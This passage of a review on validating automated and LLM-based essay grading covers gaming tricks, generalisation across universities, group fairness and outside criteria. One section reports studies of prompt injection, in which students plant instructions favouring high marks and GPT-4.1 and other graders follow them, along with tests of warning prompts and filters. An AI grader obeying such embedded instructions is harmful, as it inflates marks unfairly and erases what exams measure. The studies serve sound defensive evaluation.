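This happened because e-rater multiplied its vocabulary measure by the usual weight, even though BABEL's words were so rare that the measure's values did not overlap at all with those for real essays. The rare vocabulary also made the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a second program on e-rater's features to separate BABEL essays from real ones, and it sorted all 41,260 test essays correctly.

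Perelman replied that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise long words and learn to inflate their sentences, and he doubts that the detector would catch this. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They say their detector addresses one kind of gaming, and they expect nonsense mixed with reasonable text to be harder to detect.

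How much a student could gain from the milder version is less clear. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment in which software replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's mark did not change for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The experiment was mild, as he says, but students who have to write sensibly under time pressure can't imitate BABEL very closely. BABEL's essays prove that e-rater could give a high mark to meaningless text, but they are a poor guide to how much a typical candidate could gain.

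### Memorised text

A student can also memorise passages before the exam and insert them into the answer to whatever question comes up. The passages are usually correct and well organised, so an engine that mainly measures language will tend to give them high marks.

ETS found that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. Researchers there, quoted by Perelman, suggested that coaching schools might be teaching candidates to memorise large chunks of text, which human readers would recognise as slightly off the topic. The gap did not appear in Taiwan, where candidates speak the same language, which supports this explanation. But it is still a guess, and later ETS research pointed to other causes, including too little penalty for grammatical errors and too much credit for length. On TOEFL the gap was apparently smaller, at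 about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Korean candidates benefited similarly. Both claims come second-hand from TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation blog.

Human markers read many essays in a row, so they can notice when students use the same pattern. Perelman cites a 1983 report on placement tests at Brooklyn College, where readers found a whole batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. An engine that marks each essay on its own cannot detect this, although other software could compare the essays.

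ETS also changed the questions. Its test developers write several variants of a GRE topic, each asking about a specific aspect, so that a memorised general essay no longer answers the question. This doesn't cast suspicion on honest students, but it works only if the human or engine marking the essay can detect that it doesn't answer the question. An engine that gives more weight to form than to content may fail to do so.

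### Padding and off-topic answers with a language model

Language models are more likely to detect when an answer repeats itself or misses the question. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested this on an engine that their employer, Acuity Insights, developed for a test of personal and professional skills. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and write what they would do. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family checks the answer for relevant behaviour, and a regression converts the results into a mark from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers in several ways and had the engine mark them again.

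| Version of the answer | Average length in words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Description of the scenario added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

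Padding earned nothing, and repeating the answer lowered the average mark. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite a study of an engine built on a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, in which repeating the answer raised marks by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. Elaborate wording also had little effect. When another model rewrote the answers in harder language, the average rose by only 0.11, partly because the test is not meant to measure writing, so its designers had no reason to reward vocabulary.

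The stock sentence raised marks slightly. It also narrowed their spread, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and a student could memorise several.

Walsh and Ivan regard the off-topic results as appropriate penalties, but 2.38 may be an improvement for a weak student. Someone who would honestly get 1.5 could memorise an answer about teamwork and use it for every question on teamwork. The student would presumably memorise a good answer, whereas the 2.38 is an average over good and bad ones. Even when the question was on a different skill, only 35% of the answers got the lowest possible mark. Walsh and Ivan therefore recommend flagging unusual answers as well as marking them down.

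The results are encouraging for this engine, but these answers were about 54 words long and the test has low stakes. Students can hide padding much more easily in an essay, and a language model that assigns the mark directly, without a regression, may behave differently.

### Instructions to the engine

A student may be able to raise a mark through prompt injection, which means putting an instruction to the grader in the answer. A language model receives the rubric and the answer as one stretch of text, and it may follow instructions in either. Older engines did not have this weakness. Page's engine, for example, would only have counted features of the instruction, such as its commas.

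Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a study of trial exams in Estonia. They had GPT-4.1 mark essays on nine criteria, each worth up to 3 points. They then added an instruction favouring a high mark to each of 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays and had the model mark them again, with no protection against such instructions.

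The instruction raised every essay's mark by at least 2 of the 27 points, with an average gain of 6.43 and a maximum of 16. Human markers had given the ninth-grade essays about 16 points on average, and GPT-4.1 normally gave nearly 2 more, so a typical essay had only about 9 points left to gain. The average gain was roughly 70% of that. Because the weakest essays had the most to gain, this kind of gaming can erase the differences an exam is meant to measure.

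Karjus and colleagues tried one instruction on one model, released in April 2025, and say that this was not a systematic analysis. They expect that a person reading the essays would probably notice the instruction, and they propose that humans keep the final decision in the national exam. The result is more alarming for a teacher who pastes essays into a general-purpose model with her own prompt and reads only the marks.

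### Defences and what they cost

The easiest protection to add is a prompt that marks where the student's answer begins and ends, with a warning to treat everything in between as material to assess. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on five models, using real answers to 30 questions in four subjects. The warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1% on average. They reduced the gains from most kinds of injection, but for four of the five models more than 30% of attempts still raised the mark. Li and colleagues counted any rise as a success, so some of these will be ordinary variation between runs. In one small model, a warning placed before the student's text drew more of the model's attention away from the injected instruction than a warning placed after it.

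A *filter* is a separate program that checks each answer before the engine marks it. The best one overall caught 94% of answers that used a familiar type of trick and 78% of those that used a less familiar one. Another caught 96% of the familiar type but only 3% of the less familiar one. Developers train filters on known tricks, so a high detection rate is little evidence that a filter will catch a new one. Li and colleagues also assumed that every answer the filter caught would get the mark it would have earned without the trick, but in practice somebody has to remove the instruction and mark the answer again.

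Filters also flag honest students. A persuasive essay that ends by telling its readers what to do might look suspicious, as might a computing answer about prompt injection. The figures for the best filter imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 in every 1,000 honest answers. Suppose 100,000 students sit an exam and 500 of them try an injection. The filter catches 470 of the 500, but it also flags about 400 of the others, so nearly half the students it flags have done nothing wrong. They lose little if a flag only leads to a human reading their answer, but a zero or an accusation of cheating would do them serious harm.

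Before adding their BABEL detector to e-rater, Cahill and colleagues tested how often it flagged real exam essays. It flagged 90 of 434,656, according to their results by task. (Their abstract gives 76, but that is the figure for only one of the five tasks.) Human markers had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or no mark. That is a very low rate of false alarms, but some of the flagged essays were honest attempts. One is a struggling student's summary of a text about flatworms, full of misspelled long words. Students who are still learning the language are among the most likely to set off a detector for strange language. Cahill and colleagues would send flagged essays to a human, or report a zero where no human is available, as in online practice, though a zero would be unfair to a student who had made an honest attempt.

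Having humans mark the essays can remove most of the incentive to game an engine. In the GRE, a human reader marks every essay, and e-rater's score is used only to check that mark. If the two disagree, a second human reads the essay, and the final mark always comes from humans. Fooling e-rater therefore usually leads only to a second human reading. A candidate might still benefit if the first reader was too generous, because e-rater's inflated score would match that mark and no second human would read the essay. This approach requires at least one human reading per essay, which gives up much of the saving that makes engines attractive.

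For questions with a known right answer, a developer can have the model compare the student's answer with a reference answer. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) found that manipulating the text nearly always lowered the marks under this method. Other language models wrote those answers, though, and students might be more inventive. The method also needs a reference answer, and an essay question such as whether to close a main street has no single one.

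Exam boards can also make it harder for students to practise against the grader. Perelman learned what raised e-rater's scores by paying for marks on one essay after another. A board can slow this down by limiting the number of marked attempts or by giving comments without a mark, but this also withholds marks that honest students want. None of these measures deals with essays written by a chatbot, which may contain no tricks.

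### Testing an engine against students who adapt

Archived essays are useful for estimating false alarms, but they can't show how many students would get past a detector, because hardly any of their writers were trying to. Editing old essays, as Walsh and Ivan did, goes further but covers only the tricks the researchers thought of. Cahill and colleagues describe experiments by Higgins and Heilman in which three open-source engines for short answers varied greatly in how easily padding or words copied from the question could fool them. A developer could not have predicted from the design alone which engines would be vulnerable.

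An exam board could instead repeat the 2001 challenge with students like its own candidates. It would tell them whatever a determined student could find out about the engine, let them submit several versions of an essay, show them the mark each time and pay them for every mark they gain. Some revisions will be real improvements, so trained markers who do not know which version is which should mark the first and last versions too. The quantity of interest is

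gain from gaming = rise in the engine's mark − rise in the markers' mark

If the engine's mark rises from 11 to 14 and the human markers' rises from 11 to 12, two of the engine's three extra marks came from gaming. The board should report both the average gain from gaming and how many students could cross the pass mark this way, because an average near zero can hide a method that works well for weak writers. After each repair to the engine, the board needs new recruits to try to game it, because otherwise it learns only that the old tricks have stopped working.

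Software can stand in for students in these tests at lower cost, but a weak attacker makes an engine look safer than it is. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model rewrote scientific papers over ten rounds to raise their scores from an AI reviewer, and it was allowed to invent evidence. The score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 28%. The model rarely invented evidence and mostly added detail about methods. The gain may therefore have been modest because the attack was weak, and some of the added detail may have made the papers better.

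Testing has to continue once the engine is in use, because students and coaching companies will keep learning how to raise marks without better work. Each year the board can have people mark a random sample of scripts, including ones that no filter has flagged, and compare the engine's average with theirs. In the earlier example, one student in five padded and the engine's average rose by 0.3 marks. With 1,000 scripts in each year's sample, the random error in the yearly change in the gap between the two averages would be about 0.11 marks, so the board would probably notice a rise of that size.

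This comparison reveals only the tricks that don't fool the markers. If padding impresses them too, both averages rise and the gap stays the same. The board can check for this by slipping padded copies of old essays into the markers' batches.

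## Whether marks hold across tasks, institutions, student groups and time

The agreement figures and experiments described so far come from particular sets of scripts, but an exam board wants to use its engine on others. In the validity argument, generalisation is the inference from one mark to the average a student would get on many similar essays. An engine must also mark answers to next year's questions, work from other schools and work by students of every background just as well as it marked the scripts in the study. Researchers test this by keeping the engine the same and changing the task, institution, student group or date.

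### New tasks

An engine trained on essays about closing a main street may learn that good ones mention bus routes and shop takings, which won't help it mark essays about school uniforms. Developers usually test an engine on essays left out of its training, but if those essays answer the same question, the test can't reveal this weakness. A stricter test excludes every essay on one question from training, then uses those essays to test the engine. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2018 in which quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.225 lower for engines meant to work across questions than for engines fitted to one. A drop of that size would take an engine from 0.80, above the usual threshold of 0.70, to below 0.60.

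A prompted language model isn't trained on the question, so it should avoid this problem, but a model and prompt chosen for one task may not suit another. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tried 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, under 523 prompt configurations. The models marked 631 answers in German to four economics tasks and four medicine tasks, using 103 criteria in all. Between two and five people had already marked the answers, and the study tested whether a model could replace one of them without lowering agreement within the group.

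For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt met the standard. But across all combinations and criteria, only 14.6% of results met it, and the best combination changed with the task and the criterion. Baumartz and colleagues describe the 91 as a best case. With hundreds of combinations to choose from, a few will succeed partly by luck, and replacing a marker who disagrees with everyone else raises agreement almost automatically. A school needs to know whether a combination chosen on seven of these tasks would also work on the eighth.

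Marking that varies in accuracy between topics can be unfair as well as inaccurate, since students rarely choose the question. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, fitted a small model related to BERT to the essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition and found signs that the gap between its marks and human marks varied by topic. They also split essays into halves and compared the model's marks for each half, which gave reliabilities between 0.77 and 0.92. This is a useful check for erratic marking, but it can't replace a test on new questions, because both halves are on the same topic and were written by the same student on the same day.

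### Three universities

Universities set different work, teach different students and have their own marking habits. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) covers 761 psychology assignments that staff had marked for real degrees: 133 at the University of Cambridge, 456 at Manchester Metropolitan University and 172 at the University of Nottingham. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked them in March 2026 on the usual British scale from 0 to 100, without seeing any marked examples.

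The 27 prompts combined three choices, each with three options:

- The prompt contained no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- It gave no information about the usual spread of grades, or the percentage of students in each degree class, or those percentages with a warning that language models tend to avoid the ends of the scale.
- It asked for a mark directly, or for a judgement on each criterion first, or for a degree class first.

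Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to find the prompt with the smallest error for each model, and measured agreement on the other 608.

| QWK with human marks | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Best combination of the three | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |

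No value in the table reaches 0.70. GPT-5.4 came first at Cambridge and last at the other two universities, so a department in Manchester that relied on the Cambridge results would have bought the worst of the three models for its own students.

The effect of the prompt depended on the model. Gemini's root-mean-square error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across the 27 prompts, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Neither the full rubric nor the warning about avoiding the ends of the scale helped any model, and the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. The best prompts also differed between universities, although chance may explain some of that difference because the Cambridge comparison used only 27 assignments.

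The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. A university could get the closest agreement by leaving out its published criteria, but it would then have trouble telling a student that the mark came from applying them.

The combined models' marks differed from the human marks by an average of 8.3 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Little of this gap arose from the universities' different mixes of grades. The models were most accurate on work that markers had put in the 60s, and Cambridge had more of it, but Corsi and colleagues calculated that giving both universities the same mix would remove only 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark gap. The rest came from lower accuracy at Manchester Metropolitan on work of the same class. Among assignments in the 60s, the average difference was 5.4 marks there and 2.4 at Cambridge.

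The reason for this is unclear. All the Cambridge assignments were exam essays, whereas Manchester's included coursework essays, case studies and research reports. Within Manchester, the models marked research reports 6.0 marks too low on average and coursework essays only 1.4 too low, but the size of their errors, ignoring direction, was similar for every type of assignment. The human marks may also have been less reliable in Manchester, but Corsi and colleagues could not test that because each assignment had only one final mark.

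### Marks squeezed towards the middle

All three models avoided the ends of the scale at all three universities, and the standard deviation of their marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks. The result matters most to students near the ends, where the models gave work that human markers had placed below 50 an average of 11.6 marks too many, and work that had received a First (70 or more) an average of 11.9 too few.

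Universities often compensate for unreliable markers by averaging the marks of two, which works because different people make different mistakes. The three models largely made the same mistakes, all erring in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. An average weighted by each model's past accuracy was therefore no better than the best single model at any of the universities, within the margin of error. However, averaging means a university doesn't need to know in advance which model is best.

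Some of this pattern would appear even if the models were perfect. Some assignments with a human mark of 45 deserved 50 but had a severe marker. A model that correctly gives them 50 will seem too generous, and three such models will seem to share an error that was actually the marker's. Random error also spreads out human marks. If their reliability is 0.6, the standard deviation of the true scores is only 0.77 times that of the human marks (the square root of 0.6), so a perfect model's marks would look too narrowly spread by the same factor.

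Marker error can't fully explain why Gemini's marks at Cambridge were less spread out than the human marks. Their spread was 0.46 times that of the human marks, and a perfect engine would produce that ratio only if the human marks had a reliability of about 0.21. But the research on British psychology markers that Corsi and colleagues cite mostly reports correlations of 0.47 or above between two markers.

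Simple corrections helped a little. Adding 3.9 marks to every mark Claude awarded raised its overall QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching its marks to match the spread of the human marks raised QWK further, to 0.491, but the average error went up to 7.6 because stretching enlarges the errors along with the real differences. A developer who reported only QWK could present the stretched marks as an improvement.

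### What the models gave credit for

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary range, sentence length and spelling errors. Human marks were reliably related to five of them, and the models' combined marks to 20. When the researchers condensed the features into six broader qualities, long, information-rich work and varied vocabulary went with higher marks from both people and models. Complex, hard-to-read sentences went with higher marks from every model but had no detectable relation to the human marks.

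Together with the university, the six qualities accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Human marks contain random error, which can't be predicted, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. But even if half the variation in human marks were random, the qualities and the university would account for only about 22% of the rest. The models therefore seem to follow the surface of the writing more closely than human markers do. The study measured correlations, so it can't show that the sentences themselves raised the marks. Showing that would take the kind of edits described earlier.

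### Newer models

Researchers are already using newer models than these three to grade essays, and better models may compress the range of marks less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.1 graded essays on several qualities after seeing the same two sample essays per quality that the human graders had trained on. Shared samples should bring AI and human marks closer together than the instructions alone used in the three-university study, but evaluators still need to check this.

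The best results for a newer model come from mathematics. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian entrance examination for engineering students. Working from an image of each answer, the model marked each criterion, such as finding both square roots, as met or not met. An ordinary program then added up the points. The correlation between these totals and the human totals ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 across the exam's four papers.

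The typical errors in mathematics were about the same size as in psychology, although the correlations were much higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed the human total by 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale on average, and the three older models missed by 5.0 to 8.6 marks out of 100. The correlations differ so much partly because the mathematics marks were more spread out, with standard deviations of 21% to 24% of the scale, compared with 7% to 11% in psychology. A five-mark error is much more likely to change the order of students who are five marks apart than of students who are 20 marks apart. An engine validated on a paper with widely spread marks may therefore do badly in a department where nearly everyone gets between 55 and 70.

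### Eight engines and up to 55 markers

The validation by Wilkens and colleagues, published in June 2026, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the three-university study. It covers only one examination, the Test de connaissance du français (TCF), which people take for purposes including French citizenship and immigration to Canada. But for 961 of the essays, the examining body collected marks from at least nine people per essay, and from up to 55 where markers disagreed.

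All eight engines were trained rather than prompted. They used CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and seven also used measured features of the language. The researchers trained them on a collection of 27,683 essays answering 852 different questions, to place each essay at one of six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). Two people had marked most of those essays. The table compares the best engine with single markers on both collections.

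| | Same level, ordinary essays | QWK, ordinary essays | Same level, many-marker essays | QWK, many-marker essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best engine | 60% | 0.89 | 67% | 0.92 |
| Single markers | 75% | 0.91 | 59% and 65% | 0.88 and 0.89 |

The markers seem clearly better than the engine on the ordinary essays, but their own marks had helped to decide the correct level, so they were partly agreeing with themselves. When a large group of markers set the standard, each person's mark counted for little, and the best engine did better than the two markers chosen for comparison. Those two still had a small advantage because they belonged to the group.

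Better human marks also changed the explanation for the engine's errors. The engine recognised only about 40% of the C2 essays in the ordinary set, and Wilkens and colleagues first suspected that its features could not separate the most advanced writers. But it did much better at C2 on the essays with many markers, because part of the problem had been that two markers often disagree about what counts as C2.

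This is good evidence that the engine can estimate what a large group of TCF markers would decide. It doesn't show whether the engine would work for another examination, and even in this one it can't recognise an off-topic answer. The examining body uses an engine alongside human markers. The French results also make the low agreement in Manchester harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the agreement would have been with nine markers per assignment. Having several people mark even 50 assignments at each university would do much to answer that question.

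### Marking the same script again

The usual measure of repeatability is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between scripts rather than between runs. An ICC of 1 means each script gets the same mark on every run. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The ICC was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.999 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.968 for GPT-5.4. It was 0.99 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the Belgian mathematics papers.

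GPT-5.4's marks had an ICC of 0.968, but it put 13% of the assignments in more than one degree class over the five runs. When a mark is close to a boundary, a small change can move it into another class. The researchers had also chosen the 165 assignments to cover every class, which spreads out the marks and so raises the ICC. How often the grade changes is more informative for a student than the ICC.

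*Temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, also affects how consistently it marks. The studies above that report temperature set it to zero. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, fell from 0.985 at temperature 0 to 0.750 at temperature 1. A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot usually can't see or change this setting. In AlGhamdi's own trial, Claude Opus 4.6 marked 15 exam papers twice, a week apart, with an ICC of 0.96, though 15 papers are too few to show much about rare large changes in marks.

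The research he cites also found that the more consistent models were not more accurate, which is unsurprising because a model can make the same mistakes consistently.

### When the provider changes the model

Repeating a test in the same week does not show whether marks will change after an update. Corsi and colleagues tested fixed versions, so they did not measure the effect of an update, but their results give a rough idea of the effect of switching models. Across all three universities, Claude Opus 4.6 marked an average of 3.6 marks below the human markers, and Gemini 3 Flash 1.5 below. Switching from Claude to Gemini between two summers would raise the average by about two marks even if the students' work stayed the same, on a scale where ten marks separate most degree classes.

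A university can check whether an update has changed the marking by having the old and new versions mark the same set of scripts, which several people have already marked. It should compare the marks at each level of quality, because an update that raised marks for weak work and lowered them for strong work could leave the average unchanged. It also needs to choose the prompt again, since the best prompt was different for each of the three models. The check requires access to the old version, which the provider may already have withdrawn. Open-weight models avoid this problem because an institution can keep its own copy.

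Human markers' standards also drift from year to year, and this is hard to notice when they all drift together. Corsi and colleagues suggest measuring the drift against a frozen model, which always gives the same script the same mark. This could be done without affecting any student's grade.

### What it means for marks to be equally valid

According to the American testing *Standards*, as Debelak and Ziegler explain, fairness requires scores to mean the same thing for everyone who takes the test. Specialists call this *comparable validity*. If 14 out of 20 is good evidence that a native speaker can argue in writing, it should be equally good evidence for someone who learned English at twelve. Students of equal ability should get the same marks on average whatever their group, and the errors should be no larger for one group than another.

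The easiest check is to subtract the average human mark from the average engine mark in each group, but this raw gap can mislead. Suppose students in group A have an average true score of 14 and students in group B an average of 10, and human marks are right on average. Engine 1 squeezes everyone's marks halfway towards 12:

mark = 12 + 0.5 × (true score − 12)

Engine 2 does the same but then takes one mark off every student in group B.

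| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 14 | 10 |
| Engine 1, average mark | 13 | 11 |
| Engine 1, raw gap | −1 | +1 |
| Engine 1, mark for a true score of 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Engine 2, average mark | 13 | 10 |
| Engine 2, raw gap | −1 | 0 |
| Engine 2, mark for a true score of 12 | 12 | 11 |

Engine 1 treats students of equal ability identically, even though the raw gap is two marks in group B's favour. Engine 2 penalises every student in group B, but the raw gap still favours the group by one mark. A board has to compare students with the same true score to see how each engine treats the group.

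But it can't observe true scores, and matching students on a single human mark creates a new error. Suppose one marker's marks have a reliability of 0.5 within each group. A student in group A who got 12 is then more likely to be a better student who was unlucky, and a student in group B with the same mark is more likely to be a weaker one who was lucky. Their true scores average 13 and 11, so engine 1 gives them 12.5 and 11.5 and looks biased against group B by a whole mark. Matching on the average of nine markers' marks shrinks this false gap to 0.2, which is another reason to pay for several markers on at least some scripts.

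Engine 1 can still harm students, even though it treats both groups equally at every level of ability. It keeps students in the right order, so a college that takes those with the highest marks admits the same students. But if the college requires a fixed mark of 14, a student needs a true score of 16 to get in. Students with true scores from 14 to just under 16 miss out, and if marks are equally spread in the two groups, such scores are more common in group A.

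### What researchers have found about groups

The early evidence consists mostly of raw gaps between machine and human marks. In 2012 Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali of ETS compared e-rater's marks with human marks on the GRE and TOEFL by gender, ethnicity and country. The marks were very similar for most groups. The best-known exception was GRE candidates from mainland China, whom e-rater marked more than half a standard deviation higher than human markers did. Squeezing marks towards the average is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If an engine moved every mark a fifth of the way towards the average, a group would have to be 2.5 standard deviations below average to gain half a standard deviation.

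Work on language models is harder to interpret. Baumartz and colleagues cite 2024 research by Johnson and Zhang, who found that a language model gave lower marks on average than people did, and that the gap was larger for Asian American students than for others. If those students also had the highest human marks, squeezing marks into a narrower range could alone have produced some of the difference, as it did for group A.

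An engine may penalise English learners for language errors in a test of something else. Baumartz and colleagues describe an engine for marking scientific arguments, built without a language model, that gave English learners lower marks. They also review a 2025 study in which Huang and Wilson compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with trained markers on the writing of young American students. With structured prompts and examples, the models were nearly as reliable as conventional feature-based engines. Both kinds of engine gave English learners marks that differed from human marks, and the conventional engines differed more on average, despite being more reliable overall.

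A language model may also infer details about a student from an essay, even when the student's name has been removed. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which models could infer a student's first language from an essay and were most biased when they inferred it correctly.

The French validation is more encouraging. Wilkens and colleagues found no differences by gender, candidates' main language or task on the many-marker essays. One of their measures accounts for the candidate's level, which the example above shows is necessary. They did find small effects of language and task among essays whose two markers had disagreed by two levels.

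These measures express bias as the share of the variation in an engine's errors that group membership explains, so they can hide serious harm to a small group. If the best French engine marked a group making up 1% of candidates a full level too low, membership of that group would explain less than 3% of the variation in the engine's errors.

Some of the students an engine grades least accurately belong to no recorded group. Wilkens and colleagues found an essay whose writer wrote "è" instead of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight. A French reader could follow it easily, but the engine got its level badly wrong. Evaluators can find such cases only by reading the essays with the largest scoring errors.

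### When the human marks are biased

Every comparison in this section assumes that human marks are fair on average. Suppose that markers take one mark off every student in group B because they dislike some feature of those students' writing. An engine trained on these marks will learn to take off the mark too. Its raw gap will be zero in both groups, and so will the gap among students with equal human marks. An engine that marked group B correctly would appear to favour it by one mark, and a board that used human marks as its standard might adjust the engine until it was as biased as the markers.

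Adding more markers does not remove a bias they all share. A prompted language model may also have its own biases. Baumartz and colleagues cite research that found significant biases in both people and language models, differing in kind and size, so agreement between them doesn't prove that either is fair. They also cite an experiment in which feature-based engines performed better after researchers removed marker bias from the training data, which requires finding the bias first.

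Testing whether marks are fair to different student groups requires evidence from outside the marking. Researchers can have people and engines mark two versions of an essay that make the same argument, with one version using grammar or phrasing typical of a particular group. If the rubric gives no credit for those features, both versions should get the same mark, and any difference is evidence of bias in the person or engine that marked them. A college can also check whether students with the same mark go on to do equally well in each group. If students in one group regularly do better than their marks predicted, the marks were probably too low. However, markers also give the later grades, and a prejudice shared by both sets of markers would hide the problem. Machine-scored tests or anonymous work therefore make a better comparison where the subject allows it.

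## Whether higher marks mean more learning

Extrapolation is the inference from marks to what students can do elsewhere and later. A college tests this inference when it checks whether students with the same mark go on to do equally well. For the candidate who got 14 for her essay on the main street, the inference might be about how well she would do on a history essay or in next year's coursework. Agreement between the engine and the markers can't support it, because both looked at the same 400 words. The evidence has to come from an *outside criterion*, a measure of the skill that does not depend on the marks under test.

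### Course grades, portfolios and professors' opinions

Weigle (2010) compared e-rater's marks and human marks for TOEFL essays with students' assessments of their own writing, their instructors' assessments, and independent ratings of writing from outside the test. Both sets of marks correlated moderately with these measures, with few differences between them. E-rater's marks were also more consistent from one topic to another than an individual marker's.

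*Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000), a study of the GRE by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, used essays from about 900 prospective graduate students. The students had also supplied two pieces of undergraduate coursework and information about their grades. The table shows how closely each set of marks correlated with five of the nine outside measures.

| Outside measure | One reader | Two readers | E-rater | One reader and e-rater |
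|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, marked by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in writing courses | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Student's comparison of own writing with peers' | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Coursework, professors' original grades | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Achievements such as publishing an article | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

None of these correlations is high, partly because the outside measures are themselves unreliable. When students compared themselves with their peers on two occasions, their answers correlated at only 0.19. Still, e-rater's scores correlated less strongly than two readers' scores with eight of the nine measures, and adding its scores to theirs lowered the correlation with marked coursework from 0.38 to 0.36. Powers and colleagues trained e-rater on fewer than 150 essays per question, when the usual minimum was 250, so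 a version trained on more essays might have done better.

Two rows of the table compare human readers with e-rater using the same coursework. The two human readers of the GRE essays had a lead of 0.14 over e-rater when trained readers marked the coursework, but only 0.04 when the professors' grades were the criterion. Professors' grades are a noisier measure, which shrinks every difference, but some of the human advantage may also come from tastes that trained readers share. An outside criterion is less independent when the same kind of person marks it with the same kind of rubric.

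Engines' marks have sometimes matched other measures of learning more closely than human marks have. Powers and colleagues cite 1997 research by Landauer and others, in which an engine's essay marks correlated at 0.81 with a short-answer test on the same topic, compared with 0.70 for human marks. The engine ignored word order. That probably did little harm because students who understand a topic tend to use its vocabulary, but the result is little evidence of how well the engine would mark an argument.

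*Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment*, by Klobucar, Deane and colleagues, reports a 2010 trial of e-rater on first-year students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. E-rater's combined marks for two timed essays correlated at 0.39 with students' end-of-term portfolio marks and at 0.29 with their course grades. The figures for human marks on a longer essay were 0.43 and 0.35. These results don't directly compare e-rater with human markers, because students had 48 hours for the longer essay and could ask for help with it. Only 56 students had both a longer essay and a marked portfolio.

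The institute also used low e-rater marks as an early warning, so that instructors could send weak writers for tutoring. Of the 93 students with the lowest marks, only 12 ended the course with a D or an F. Klobucar and colleagues take this as a sign of the system's value, but the result would look the same if e-rater had flagged students who were never likely to get a D or an F. To find out whether the extra help made a difference, the institute would have needed a similar group of flagged students who didn't get it.

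Comparable evidence on language models is scarce. *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven scoring systems with eight language models to assess 668 answers on medical topics, and reports that a simple classifier could sort the students into performance groups almost perfectly. But the groups came from human ratings of the same answers, so the study is strong evidence about scoring and does not show whether the high scorers would reason better about a new medical question.

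### When the steadier marks are worth less

Random error in a set of marks hides part of their relation to everything else. The standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates what the correlation would be if the marks had no random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the marks)

Suppose human marks have a reliability of 0.64, an engine's marks have a reliability of 0.95, and both correlate at 0.50 with grades in next year's writing course. The correction raises the correlation to 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63, for the human marks and to 0.50/0.97, or about 0.51, for the engine's. So whatever the human markers respond to consistently accounts for about 39% of the variation in later grades, compared with about 26% for the engine, even though the engine's marks are more reliable.

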